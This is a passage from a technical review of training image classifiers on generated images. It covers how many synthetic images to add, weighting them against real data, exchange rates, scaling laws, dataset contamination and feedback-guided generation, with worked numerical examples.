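| Real | 1× | 77.3 |
| Generated from class labels | best size tested | 68.5 |
| Generated from CLIP features | 4× | 76.3 |
| Generated from DINOv2 features | 1× | 69.4 |
| Generated from DINOv2 features | 4× | 79.3 |
| Real, with Mixup | 1× | 81.6 |
| Real plus generated from class labels | 3× | 80.7 |
| Real plus generated from DINOv2 features | 3× | 82.2 |

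With DINOv2 features, training on generated images alone beat training on real ones once there were three times as many generated images. Synthetic-only training rarely beats a real-only baseline on this dataset, but the baseline was easy to improve. Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels, raised it to 81.6%, well above the best result from generated images alone. Adding generated images to the real ones scored 0.6 points higher than Mixup, but a difference that small between single runs doesn't establish an advantage.

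### How much comes from the encoder

Karthikeyan and colleagues assume that only the target dataset is available. Their generator was trained on that dataset alone, but DINOv2 was trained on 142 million other images, so the generator is not fully closed-set.

Comparing against the label-only generator gives a rough upper bound on the encoder's contribution. With twice as many generated images as real ones, label-only images raised the baseline by 3.4 points and DINOv2-conditioned images raised it by 5.0, so the encoder accounts for at most a third of the gain in augmentation. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the encoder's share is about half. In synthetic-only training, the whole lead over real photographs depends on the encoder, because the label-only images never got past 68.5%.

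Outside data may not explain all of that difference. A feature list describes one photograph, while about 1,300 photographs share each class label, so an encoder trained only on ImageNet-100 might help too. Karthikeyan and colleagues did not test such an encoder, which would be the most informative experiment to add. The amount of outside data is clearly not decisive, since CLIP had learned from more images than DINOv2 but gave lower synthetic-only accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe a related technique, REPA, which trains a generator's internal features to match DINOv2's and speeds up training more than 17-fold. The speedup could come from what DINOv2 learned from outside data, or just from a better description of the same pictures.

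For someone who only needs a classifier, adding a new last layer to DINOv2 is simpler. DINOv2 with a new last layer scored higher on the full ImageNet than any of these classifiers did on the easier ImageNet-100. Generating images from DINOv2's features makes more sense when the final classifier has to be small or when the goal is to produce images.

### Gains when training is equally long

Some of these gains may come from longer training. Karthikeyan and colleagues followed the standard ImageNet recipe, so the classifier with four times as many images presumably trained for four times as many steps. They don't report a run of that length on real images alone. Azizi and colleagues list 130 epochs for their ResNet-50, so doubling the training set doubles the steps, but they say they trained every model until it stopped improving. If so, extra steps would have done little for their baseline.

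Longer training does not explain the results of Trabucco and colleagues, because every classifier trained for 10,000 steps. It also does not explain Li and colleagues' results on small sets of bird and aircraft images, including Diff-Mix's gain of 11 points on birds. In those experiments, generated images randomly replaced real ones during training, so an epoch stayed the same length.

For classifiers trained from scratch, Li and colleagues usually added five generated images per real one, which made training on ImageNet-100 take five times as long. They did not train the baseline for longer, but some of their other runs help to separate the two effects:

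| Generated images | How they were used | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0 | 55.2 |
| Unmodified generator, strength 0.1 | Added | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Unmodified generator, strength 0.9 | Added | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| Diff-Aug, strength 0.9 | Randomly replaced real ones | 55.9 | 59.9 |
| Diff-Aug, strength 0.9 | Added | 71.4 | 68.8 |

Edits at a strength of 0.1 change little, so the second row roughly shows the effect of training longer on almost the same pictures. The gain was 5 points on Caltech-101, where the baseline itself varied by about 4 points between runs, and 3 points on CIFAR-100. Strong edits added another 8 to 10 points with equally long training. But when Diff-Aug's strong edits replaced real images and training kept its original length, most of their benefit disappeared. A classifier trained from scratch seems to need both the added variety and the longer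 training.

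## How many generated images to add, and what each is worth

Longer training may explain part of a gain from added images, but not why Azizi and colleagues lost the gain when they added five times as many generated images as they had real ones. A small calculation shows how the same generator can help or harm depending only on the number of images used.

### A toy model of adding too much

This example is only an illustration and contains no images. Someone wants to estimate an average and has n real measurements, which scatter around the true value with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the centre). They also have m generated measurements with the same scatter, but centred 0.2 too high. This offset, the bias, stands for the domain gap. If they pool everything and take the plain average, the expected squared error is

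error = (m / (n + m))² × 0.2² + 1 / (n + m)

The first term comes from the bias and grows with the generated share. The second comes from random scatter and shrinks as the total grows. With nine generated measurements for each real one, the outcome depends on how many real ones there are:

| Real | Generated | Error, real only | Error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.100 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.010 | 0.033 |

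With only ten real measurements, the average is so noisy that adding generated ones helps despite their small bias. With a hundred, the average is already accurate, and the bias can more than triple its error. In that case, the error is lowest (0.0094) with 14 generated measurements and exceeds the real-only error beyond 33. With 25 or fewer real measurements, no number of generated ones does harm. A ratio of generated to real images that worked on a small dataset may therefore fail on a large one, even with the same generator.

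### Weighting the generated data

Pooling gives the generated data 90% of the influence in both rows, simply because there are more of them. The alternative is to average each set separately and give the generated average a chosen weight α and the real one 1 − α. Writing b for the bias, the error becomes

error = α² × (b² + 1/m) + (1 − α)² / n

It is lowest where its slope with respect to α is zero, which gives

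best α = (1/n) / (1/n + 1/m + b²)

With 10 real and 90 generated measurements, the best weight is 0.66 and the error is 0.034. With 100 and 900, the best weight falls to 0.20 and the error to 0.0080, which is now below the real-only error of 0.010. Weighting avoids the harm because a weight of zero gives the real-only baseline, so the best weight cannot do worse. It does better because a small weight α reduces the error from scatter in proportion to α but adds error from bias only in proportion to α². Any positive weight less than twice the best one also beats the baseline.

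With the best weight, the formula gives 1/error = n + 1/(b² + 1/m), whereas n real measurements alone give 1/error = n. The m generated measurements are therefore worth 1/(b² + 1/m) real ones. Ninety generated measurements are worth about 20 real ones, 900 are worth about 24, and no number of them is worth more than 25.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, use the same estimation problem to argue for weighting, then extend the analysis to several kinds of regression. They note that the extra data can help even when it is unrelated to the real data. This is a form of Stein's paradox, the statistical result that pulling several estimates towards an arbitrary point by the right amount makes them more accurate on average.

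The best weight depends on the bias, which nobody knows. Jain and colleagues choose the weight by trying several and testing each on held-out real data. They also fit a law that predicts the error of any mixture from separate runs on real and on surrogate data. When they trained networks to classify film reviews, adding more reviews from another website could make the results of unweighted training worse, while results with the best weight kept improving. Their image experiment added photographs from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, so it supports weighting in general but didn't test generated images.

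In image training, the usual way to set the weight is to control what goes into each batch. For the object detectors in *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), each training image had an even chance of being real or generated, although there were ten generated images per real one. Trabucco and colleagues did the same in DA-Fusion. Half is a convention, and the toy model suggests that it is too much for a large real dataset and a generator with a noticeable bias. (The detection paper recommends values "closer to 0.0" for better generators. By its own definition of the setting, that would mean using fewer of their images, so the advice is presumably the wrong way round.)

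Odunlami and colleagues recommend making generated sets much larger than real ones, because a small set may by chance miss much of what it should cover. They see no problem with this because extra images are cheap. That is reasonable advice for training on synthetic images alone, but the extra images can do harm when they are pooled with real ones without weighting.

### How the best ratio depends on the real set

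Neural networks are more complicated than averages, but theories of regression lead to similar conclusions. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) analyses kernel regression, a method for fitting smooth curves to data, and assumes that generated samples pull the fitted curve towards the generator's approximation of the true curve. The paper derives a U-shaped error, which falls and then rises as the generated share grows. The best number of generated samples increases with the number of real ones, N, roughly as N to the power of 0.75 to 0.78. If the number of real samples grows tenfold, the best number of generated ones therefore grows only about sixfold. These figures come from an upper bound on the error, so they describe a trend and can't determine the best number for a particular dataset. The paper also reports the U shape in experiments on CIFAR-10 and brain scans.

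Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their regression model, a fixed share p of generated data adds an error of about p² times the mismatch between real and generated data, and adding more data at the same share does not remove it. Even a share of 1% can eventually stop a model from improving. They conclude that weighting schemes such as the one by Jain and colleagues cannot prevent this unless the generated share shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

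The toy model helps reconcile the two results. The best weight shrinks towards zero as the real set grows, but the size of the added error also matters. A 1% share with a bias of 0.2 adds 0.01² × 0.2² = 0.000004 to the squared error, as much as scatter contributes when averaging 250,000 real measurements. Contamination at this level would limit accuracy with millions of measurements but would be too small to notice with a thousand.

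*The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) compares thirty ratios of synthetic to real images for counting canola branches. The average error was 1.069 branches with real images alone and lowest, at 0.988, with seven synthetic images per real one. It hardly changed up to 18 per real image, but beyond about 22 the error was higher than with real images alone. The content of the images mattered more than the exact ratio. Adjusting how often each branch count appeared among 18,000 synthetic images reduced the error to as little as 0.912.

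The toy model assumes that the real data have no bias, which is not always true. *SynGallery* (2026) describes a system that recognises paintings, trained on museum catalogue photographs or on images rendered from them in a virtual gallery. With 12,403 training images in every run, replacing all the catalogue photographs with renderings raised the score from 67.18 to 73.47. Unlike the photographs, the renderings showed the paintings from several angles. The real images were apparently less similar than the renderings to the images the system received in use.

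Label errors also have a random and a systematic part. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) values a synthetic set by the relevant information it adds, minus a separate penalty for each kind of label error, and uses this trade-off to derive an optimal amount of synthetic data. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether adding an existing synthetic set lowers the error on real data. The test is meant for people with few real examples to spare, and evidence can build up as the examples come in, whereas a test with a fixed batch of 2,000 gives no result until all 2,000 are in.

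### An exchange rate for real and generated images

For image classifiers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, tried to measure the exchange rate directly:

1. They took part of a real dataset as the base set.
2. They trained classifiers on the base set plus different numbers of further real images, and on the base set plus different numbers of generated ones.
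3. They fitted a smooth function to the accuracies.
4. From that function they calculated how many generated images gave the same accuracy as a given number of real ones.

They trained a separate closed-set generator, a diffusion model, on each base set. If B is the size of the base set, R the number of real images added and S the equivalent number of generated images, the formula is

S / B = c₁^(B/k) × (c₂^(R/B) − 1)

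where k is a tenth of the full dataset, and c₁ and c₂ are fitted separately for each dataset and type of generator. If c₁ is below 1, generated images become more valuable as the base set grows. If c₂ is large, their value falls off quickly as more are added.

For ImageNet-100, k is 13,000. The closed-set generator has c₁ = 0.94 and c₂ = 37.84, and Stable Diffusion 3, an open-set generator, has 1.51 and 1.68. Suppose that someone has 26,000 photographs and wants the benefit of 13,000 more. Then B/k is 2 and R/B is 0.5:

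closed-set: S = 26,000 × 0.94² × (37.84^0.5 − 1) ≈ 118,000

Stable Diffusion 3: S = 26,000 × 1.51² × (1.68^0.5 − 1) ≈ 17,600

Matching 13,000 real photographs takes about nine closed-set images per photograph, or 1.4 from Stable Diffusion 3. At the generation times that Wang and colleagues list, making that many images on one graphics card would take about 115 hours with the closed-set generator and 34 hours with Stable Diffusion 3. By the formula, matching 26,000 photographs would take about 40,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3 or 846,000 from the closed-set generator, and the second figure is far more than anyone tested.

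The price of a usable image includes the cost of the discarded ones. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* kept 83.9% of its generated images, at about two cents per image kept. At that price, nine generated images would cost less than most single photographs that someone has to take and label. But adding more closed-set images would stop helping long before the budget ran out.

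### Checking the formula against the measurements

The accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured allow a check on their formula. The last column shows how many generated images were needed in the experiments to match the added real ones:

| Dataset and generator | Base set | Real images added | Generated images, formula | Generated images, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, closed-set | 26,000 | 13,000 | 118,000 | more than 130,000 |
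| ImageNet-100, Stable Diffusion 3 | 26,000 | 13,000 | 17,600 | 13,000 to 26,000 |
| CIFAR-10, closed-set | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,700 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 16,100 | more than 25,000 |
| CIFAR-10, closed-set | 25,000 | 25,000 | 20,200 | 50,000 to 75,000 |
| BloodMNIST, closed-set | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,300 | 6,000 to 12,000 |

The formula fits well for Stable Diffusion 3 on ImageNet-100, but in the other five rows it overstates the value of the generated images. In the third row, the measured number is close to 10,000. For BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells, the formula equates 3,300 generated images with 6,000 real ones. This result and the fifth row both contradict the paper's claim that matching real images always takes more generated ones.

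The measurements mostly support the claim but not the formula. On BloodMNIST, adding 6,000 real images gave 97.83% accuracy, adding 6,000 generated images gave 97.62%, and adding 12,000 generated images gave 97.95%. The formula's error probably comes from c₁, which Wang and colleagues fitted as 0.72 for this dataset from only two base sizes. With this value, the number of generated images needed to replace each real one falls toward zero as the base set grows. For a base set of 12,000, the formula implies that about 1,300 generated images would replace 12,000 real ones.

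In two cases on ImageNet-100, adding generated images gave slightly higher accuracy than adding the same number of photographs. Adding 650 closed-set generated images to 6,500 photographs gave 31.47%, while adding 650 photographs gave 30.37%. With 2,600 images added to 26,000 photographs, the generated images led by 0.7 points. Both leads are small enough to be chance, and they disappeared with larger additions.

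Even the measured rates may overstate the value of generated images. On CIFAR-10 and BloodMNIST, Wang and colleagues fixed the number of epochs for each base size, so classifiers with more generated images also trained for longer. The exception was the base of 26,000 on ImageNet-100, where every classifier trained for the same number of steps. On BloodMNIST, some of the benefit may also come from class balance. Its classes are unequal in size, and Wang and colleagues added the same number of generated images to each, which made the dataset more balanced, but kept the original proportions when they added real images.

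### Closed-set and open-set generators

Stable Diffusion was the better source on ImageNet-100 and usually the worse one on CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels wide:

| Real images | Generated images added | Real only | With closed-set images | With open-set images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 6,500 | 65,000 | 26.1 | 36.6 | 64.8 |
| ImageNet-100, 130,000 | 130,000 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
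| CIFAR-10, 500 | 2,500 | 33.2 | 44.6 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 25,000 | 74.2 | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50,000 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

With 500 CIFAR-10 images, the closed-set generator produces barely recognisable cats and dogs, and Stable Diffusion's outside knowledge is more useful. Five thousand of these simple pictures are enough for the closed-set generator to learn from, and its images then resemble CIFAR-10 more closely than Stable Diffusion's do. For example, Stable Diffusion may show the interior of a ship, while CIFAR-10 shows ships from outside. ImageNet-100 photographs are more varied, and even 130,000 of them were too few for the closed-set generator, which produced many distorted objects.

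The comparison on ImageNet-100 was not quite even. Stable Diffusion 3 received varied captions, and a filter removed the worst fifth of its images. The closed-set generator received only class labels and used a guidance scale of 4, which probably reduced the variety of its images. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

Closed-set images, like classical augmentation, can only make the information in the real set easier to learn. The two had effects of similar size. On the full CIFAR-10 set, a classifier trained without any augmentation reached 85.0%. Random flips raised this to 89.0%, random crops to 89.9% and an equal number of closed-set images to 90.5%. The generated images also helped when combined with flips and crops, as the last row of the table shows.

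Open-set generators don't produce useful images of every subject. Wang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3 for realistic microscope images of each blood cell type, and the results looked so unlike real cells that the team ran no classification test with them. Names such as "basophil" and "eosinophil" seem to give the model little more information than "class A" and "class B" would. The closed-set generator doesn't rely on the meaning of the names. On the full BloodMNIST set of 12,000 images, adding four times as many closed-set images raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%. Li and colleagues did get useful blood cell images from an unmodified open-set generator, but they used it to lightly edit real images, which supplied the cells' appearance.

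As in the experiments of Bartkowiak and colleagues, the source of the generated images mattered much less once there were plenty of real ones. On ten ImageNet classes, Wang and colleagues compared 13,000 images from Stable Diffusion 2, made with one simple prompt, with 13,000 from Stable Diffusion 3, made with varied captions. Training on generated images alone gave 59.9% accuracy with the Stable Diffusion 2 images and 71.9% with the Stable Diffusion 3 images. Adding 13,000 real photographs raised accuracy to 94.1% with either set.

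### What 64 million generated images were worth

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of how the value of generated images changes with their number. Its generators, Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Google's Muse, are now old, but few later experiments are as large. In many areas of machine learning, the loss (a measure of error) follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to 1/Dᵏ, where D is the number of training examples. If k is 0.3, doubling the data reduces the loss by 19%. A larger k means that extra data help more. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line with slope −k.

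Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on generated versions of ImageNet and found that performance followed a power law in the number of training images, from 125,000 to 4 million. The slope was clearly shallower than for real photographs, but it depended on the settings. The table shows accuracy on two of their test sets, ImageNet-V2 and a collection of sketches. All the generated images are from Stable Diffusion. The largest training sets are 1.3 million real photographs and 64 million generated images.

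| Training images | ImageNet-V2, 125,000 | 1 million | Largest set | Sketches, 125,000 | 1 million | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 36.3 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 5.7 | 29.4 | 31.2 |
| Class names, guidance 7.5 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 6.8 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| Class names, guidance 2 | 22.3 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 6.6 | 23.0 | 32.4 |
| 80 prompt templates, guidance 2 | 19.6 | 40.4 | 49.6 | 7.6 | 33.5 | 44.7 |
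| Captions of real photographs, guidance 2 | 22.5 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 19.5 | 32.2 |

Going from 1 million to 64 million generated images raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 1.7 points at the default guidance scale, and by 9.7 points with captions and weaker guidance. Even with captions and weaker guidance, 64 million images only matched about half a million photographs, which gave 55.7% accuracy. Most of the gain came before 8 million images. Fan and colleagues think the classifier had become too small for the data, and accuracy leveled off somewhat later with a larger one.

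Generated images scaled better than photographs on the test of sketches and artistic renditions, and for a minority of ordinary classes. On the sketches and renditions, training on a million images from the 80 templates beat training on the whole real set. Some of these templates are prompts for drawings, as in Bansal and Grover's experiments. For the ordinary classes, such as bighorn sheep and spotlights, classifiers trained on generated images already did better than those trained on photographs with fewer than a million images. By contrast, classifiers learned classes such as night snakes and European green lizards poorly from the images of all three generators.

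For single classes, the slope depended on how reliably a separate classifier recognised the generated objects, and hardly at all on how varied the images were. If the generator produces the wrong kind of snake, for example, more images of it will not help, however varied they are. Variety does matter in comparisons of whole generated sets, but those comparisons change the generator or its settings, whereas here only the class changed.

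### Adding one generated image per caption

Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP models on up to 371 million captioned web images. For the mixed runs, Stable Diffusion made one image from each caption, and the program picked the real or the generated image at random each time it used the caption. Neither the number of captions nor the length of training changed, so longer training cannot explain the gains. These are the zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet:

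| Captions | Generated only | Real only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.1 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 2 million | 10.7 | 10.6 | 19.8 |
| 4 million | 19.8 | 21.7 | 30.6 |
| 16 million | 37.7 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| 32 million | 43.8 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| 64 million | 48.0 | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| 371 million | 55.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 |

The ratio was one to one throughout, but the benefit fell from 9.2 points at 2 million captions to nothing at 371 million, the same pattern as in the toy model. Adding generated images gave 83% of the gain from doubling the real data at 2 million captions, and 52% at 32 million. These figures slightly understate the value of the generated images, because the runs with twice as many real pairs also trained for twice as long.

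### When generated images get into a dataset by accident

Many image datasets come from the web, which now contains a great many generated pictures. Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, simulated the result by replacing part of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion images made from the prompt "A photo of" plus the class name. For comparison, they replaced the same share with photographs from WebVision, a collection of search results for the same class names. A ResNet-50 reached these accuracies:

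| Share of ImageNet replaced | With generated images | With other web photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| 20% | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| 40% | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| 80% | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| All | 15.7 | 61.3 |

When generated images replaced up to 80% of the ImageNet photographs, at least half of the loss also occurred when real web photographs replaced them instead, so that part came from having fewer ImageNet photographs, not from the generator. The generated images were far worse than the web photographs only when no ImageNet photographs remained. Keeping even a small share of real photographs therefore prevents most of the damage.

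Hataya and colleagues also added generated images without removing any real ones. When they started with only 5% of ImageNet, filling in the other 95% with generated images raised accuracy from 44.7% to 52.1%, although web photographs raised it to 61.4%. When they started with all of ImageNet, adding 20% more images made no difference, adding 40% lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and adding 80% lowered it by 0.7 points.

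However, generated images did not always help when real data was scarce. The researchers fine-tuned BLIP, a pretrained image-captioning model, on 5% of a captioning dataset. Filling in the rest with generated images lowered its main score from 1.290 to 1.220. A pretrained model needs few examples to do well, so generated images can reduce random error only slightly, and the bias they add probably outweighs that benefit.

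Training without labels was more robust to generated images, and wrong labels cannot harm it. Hataya and colleagues trained a network to fill in hidden parts of images, then tested its features with linear probing. Accuracy was 43.9% after training on real images, 44.1% when 40% of the images were generated, and 38.8% when all of them were.

A detector could filter generated images out of a contaminated dataset. A simple one built on ready-made features distinguished Stable Diffusion images from ImageNet photographs with about 85% accuracy, which Hataya and colleagues considered unsatisfactory. Wang and colleagues trained whole networks for the task and exceeded 98% on several generators. But each detector had trained on images from the generator it had to recognise, and someone collecting pictures from the web will not know which generators made them.

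Contamination could build up if new generators are trained on images from old ones. Hataya and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on the contaminated versions of ImageNet. As the generated share rose from zero to 80%, the recall of the new model's images fell from 0.644 to 0.490, meaning they covered less of the variety in real images.

Two theoretical studies calculate how much weight real data should get when each new model is trained partly on the previous model's output, over many rounds. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), each round combines a fresh batch of real data with an equally large batch generated from the previous estimate. The best weight for the real data is one divided by the golden ratio, or about 0.62. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) derives the same weight for a type of regression with more parameters than data points,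 and shows that the best weight is at least one half in every case it considers.

The toy model gives the same answer if the generated measurements have no fixed bias and scatter around the last estimate. With n real and n generated measurements per round, the squared error settles at 0.62/n with the best weight and 0.67/n with equal weights, compared with 1/n for the newest real batch alone. If the real data get no weight, the error grows by 1/n every round. The generated measurements help because they carry information from earlier real batches. If those batches were kept, pooling them would lower the error further.

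## Choosing which images to make and which to keep

Adding more generated images of the same kind soon stops helping, so researchers have looked for ways to make or keep only the useful ones. The full procedure is a loop:

1. Train a classifier on the images at hand.
2. Find where it is weak, for example on rare classes or on pictures it is unsure about.
3. Generate images for those weak spots.
4. Discard the images that seem wrong.
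5. Retrain with the rest, and start again if accuracy is still rising.

Plain filtering uses only step 4, and most targeting methods run the loop once. With medical images, experts often decide by eye which ones to discard, but the methods in this section are automatic.

### Filtering by CLIP similarity

The standard filter uses CLIP to score how well each image matches its class name, then keeps the best matches. Geng and colleagues scored each image against several phrasings of the name, used the highest score, and kept the top 30% of each class. An image labelled "dog" that contains no dog scores low, so the filter will probably remove it.

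Suppose a generator makes six pictures for the label "labrador" and the filter keeps the top half. The scores are invented:

| Picture | Label correct? | CLIP score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador on a lawn, facing the camera | yes | 0.31 | yes |
| Another labrador on a lawn, facing the camera | yes | 0.30 | yes |
| Golden retriever on a lawn | no | 0.29 | yes |
| Labrador swimming, only its head visible | yes | 0.25 | no |
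| Labrador from behind, at dusk | yes | 0.23 | no |
| Empty lawn | no | 0.17 | no |

The filter removes the image of an empty lawn but keeps the one showing the wrong breed, and it discards the two images that would have been most useful for training the classifier. Keeping a fixed share also ignores how many images in a class are wrong. Stable Diffusion generated butterflies for the dog breed "papillon", so the best 30% of those images were presumably butterflies too.

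Experiments show little benefit on average from filtering generated images. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) ranked images by their similarity to two prompts, one for the class and one for the style. Discarding the worst 10%, 25% or 50% did not consistently improve results. *Diffusion Curriculum* (Liang, Bhardwaj and Zhou, 2024) compared three minimum scores for keeping an image. On ImageNet classes the choice hardly mattered, because Stable Diffusion generates most of them well. On wildlife-camera photographs, where the generated images varied more in quality, training with the middle threshold gave a result of 54.3, against 50.9 with a looser one and 52.8 with a stricter one. The stricter threshold kept images of more typical-looking animals, which resembled the real photographs less.

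Karthikeyan and colleagues generated twice as many images as they needed, then removed both typical and odd ones by dropping the quarter of each class nearest to the class average and the quarter farthest from it. Accuracy was 0.6 points higher than with an unfiltered set of the same final size when they used DINOv2 features, 1.1 points higher with DINOv3 features, and 1.0 points lower with CLIP features. Keeping all the images would probably have helped more, since tripling the DINOv2 set raised accuracy by about eight points.

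A filter can also use the classifier's own loss to discard the images that fit their labels worst. *FreeMask* (2023) does this for individual pixels in segmentation. But a half-trained classifier may rely on superficial cues. *CLIPCleaner* (Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2024) found that many web images wrongly labelled "tench", a fish, had a low loss because their colours or textures resembled those of tench photographs. CLIP correctly rejected them.

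CLIP also makes mistakes, such as giving high scores to the deformed flutes. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, so if the generator handles a class name poorly, the CLIP filter may too, and then it can't detect the generator's mistakes.

### Steering the generator towards uncertain pictures

Generating only useful images avoids the waste of discarding most of them. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, do this with feedback from a classifier:

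1. Train a classifier on the real, unbalanced dataset.
2. Give a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 the class name and the CLIP features of a random photograph from the class, with some features set to zero for variety.
3. At every fifth of the 30 denoising steps, estimate the finished picture, run the classifier on it and shift the picture slightly in the direction that makes the classifier less certain.
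4. Generate until every class has 1,300 images, and train a new classifier on the real and generated images together.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p stands for the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes. The researchers also tried the classifier's loss, which is −log p for the intended class, and a hardness score based on how far a picture's features lie from the class average. An invented example shows how entropy and loss differ for three pictures labelled "labrador":

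| Picture | p(labrador) | p(golden retriever) | p(other) | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical labrador | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Labrador in deep shade | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Golden retriever | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.15 |

Loss is highest for the mislabelled picture, so a generator that seeks high loss may produce dogs of the wrong breed. Entropy is highest for the difficult but correct one. The results on ImageNet-LT, the unbalanced version of ImageNet, fit this explanation. Common classes have more than 100 photographs each and rare ones fewer than 20:

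| Method | Images generated | Common | Medium | Rare | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only, standard loss | – | 65.3 | 36.5 | 8.2 | 43.4 |
| Real only, balanced loss | – | 60.9 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 51.0 |
| Text prompts, no feedback | 1.3 million | 64.8 | 54.6 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| Feedback from hardness | 1.3 million | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Feedback from loss | 1.3 million | 66.1 | 57.7 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
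| Feedback from entropy | 1.3 million | 69.8 | 62.3 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| Fill-Up | 2.6 million | 69.0 | 62.3 | 54.6 | 63.7 |

All the feedback runs used the balanced loss, which corrects a classifier's tendency to guess common classes. Entropy feedback raised accuracy on rare classes by almost nine points over plain text prompts. It also beat Fill-Up, an earlier method based on textual inversion, by one point overall with half as many images. That lead may not come from the images, because filling each training batch with equal numbers of real and generated images added nearly four points by itself.

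Generating the guided images took more computation than generating twice as many ordinary ones. A guided image took 21.9 seconds on one graphics processor, and an ordinary one took 3.8 seconds. At those speeds, 1.3 million guided images take about 7,900 hours, and 2.6 million ordinary ones take about 2,800.

The hardness-guided images had the highest coverage of the real data (0.82) and the entropy-guided images the lowest (0.61), but the entropy-guided images led to higher accuracy, so choosing by coverage would have meant choosing the wrong method. Coverage measures resemblance to the real data, which makes it a poor guide when the aim is to produce unusual images.

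Feedback also helped with rare groups within classes. The NICO++ dataset contains images of 60 kinds of animals and objects in six settings, and some combinations have no training photographs. On the worst combination, accuracy was 35.0% with real images and 32.7% after adding 229,000 images generated from text prompts. With entropy feedback it reached 49.2%, and average accuracy stayed at 85.3%. Stronger feedback lowered the worst-group score to 42.1%. Feedback from the classifier can make an image so atypical that it no longer shows the intended class, and it cannot produce anything the generator never learned.

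### Deliberate practice

The classifier in that method gives feedback once, after it has finished training. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, repeat the feedback throughout training:

1. Generate a starting set, such as 130,000 images for ImageNet-100, and train on it.
2. Check accuracy on real validation photographs at regular intervals.
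3. When accuracy stops rising, generate new images with high entropy under the current classifier and add them to the set.
4. Continue in this way, and add nothing more in the final phase of training.

Deliberate practice needed far fewer images than static sets, which are generated in full before training starts. On ImageNet-100, 400,000 images from deliberate practice matched 3 million static ones (7.5 times as many), and on the full ImageNet, 640,000 beat 13 million (about 20 times as many). Both methods used the same number of training steps. The reduction was smaller against published results, but still large. With 6.5 million images, deliberate practice reached 54.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as Fan and colleagues had reached with 64 million. The same type of network reached 82.6% with 1.3 million photographs.

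All these classifiers trained on generated images alone, so the savings may not hold when generated images are added to real ones. The method also needs labelled photographs to decide when to add images. On the full ImageNet it used 50,000 of them, which could instead be used for training.

In a separate test, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared guidance with filtering. They added 130,000 images to a half-trained classifier, either by guided generation or by picking the highest-entropy images from a pool of up to 2.4 million. Both methods helped up to a point and then did harm, probably because the most uncertain images include defective ones. Guidance took 1.82 times as long per image, but filtering required about five times as much computation in total to reach a similar accuracy.

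The case for repeated feedback is that a classifier's weaknesses change during training. The guided pictures of school buses had odd colours early in training, and odd shapes and viewpoints later. The researchers also found that the classifier had made fewer errors earlier on the pictures it got wrong when they were added. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the error on those pictures was by definition 100% when they were added and could not have been higher at any other time.

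### Slowly learned photographs

TADA, or targeted diffusion augmentation, picks real photographs to make variants of. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, describe the steps:

1. Train a classifier for a few epochs.
2. Sort each class's photographs into two clusters according to the classifier's outputs, and select the cluster with the higher average loss.
3. Edit the selected photographs with GLIDE, under a prompt such as "a photo of a dog".
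4. Train again from the start on all the photographs and the edits.

The selected photographs tend to show small, partly hidden or cluttered objects. In CIFAR-10 they make up about 30% of the training set. These are the error rates of a ResNet-18, so lower is better:

| Photographs selected | Added for each one | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.07 |
| Slowly learned | 1 exact copy | 4.79 |
| Slowly learned | 4 exact copies | 4.98 |
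| Slowly learned | 1 generated variant | 4.57 |
| Slowly learned | 4 generated variants | 4.42 |
| High loss | 4 generated variants | 4.77 |
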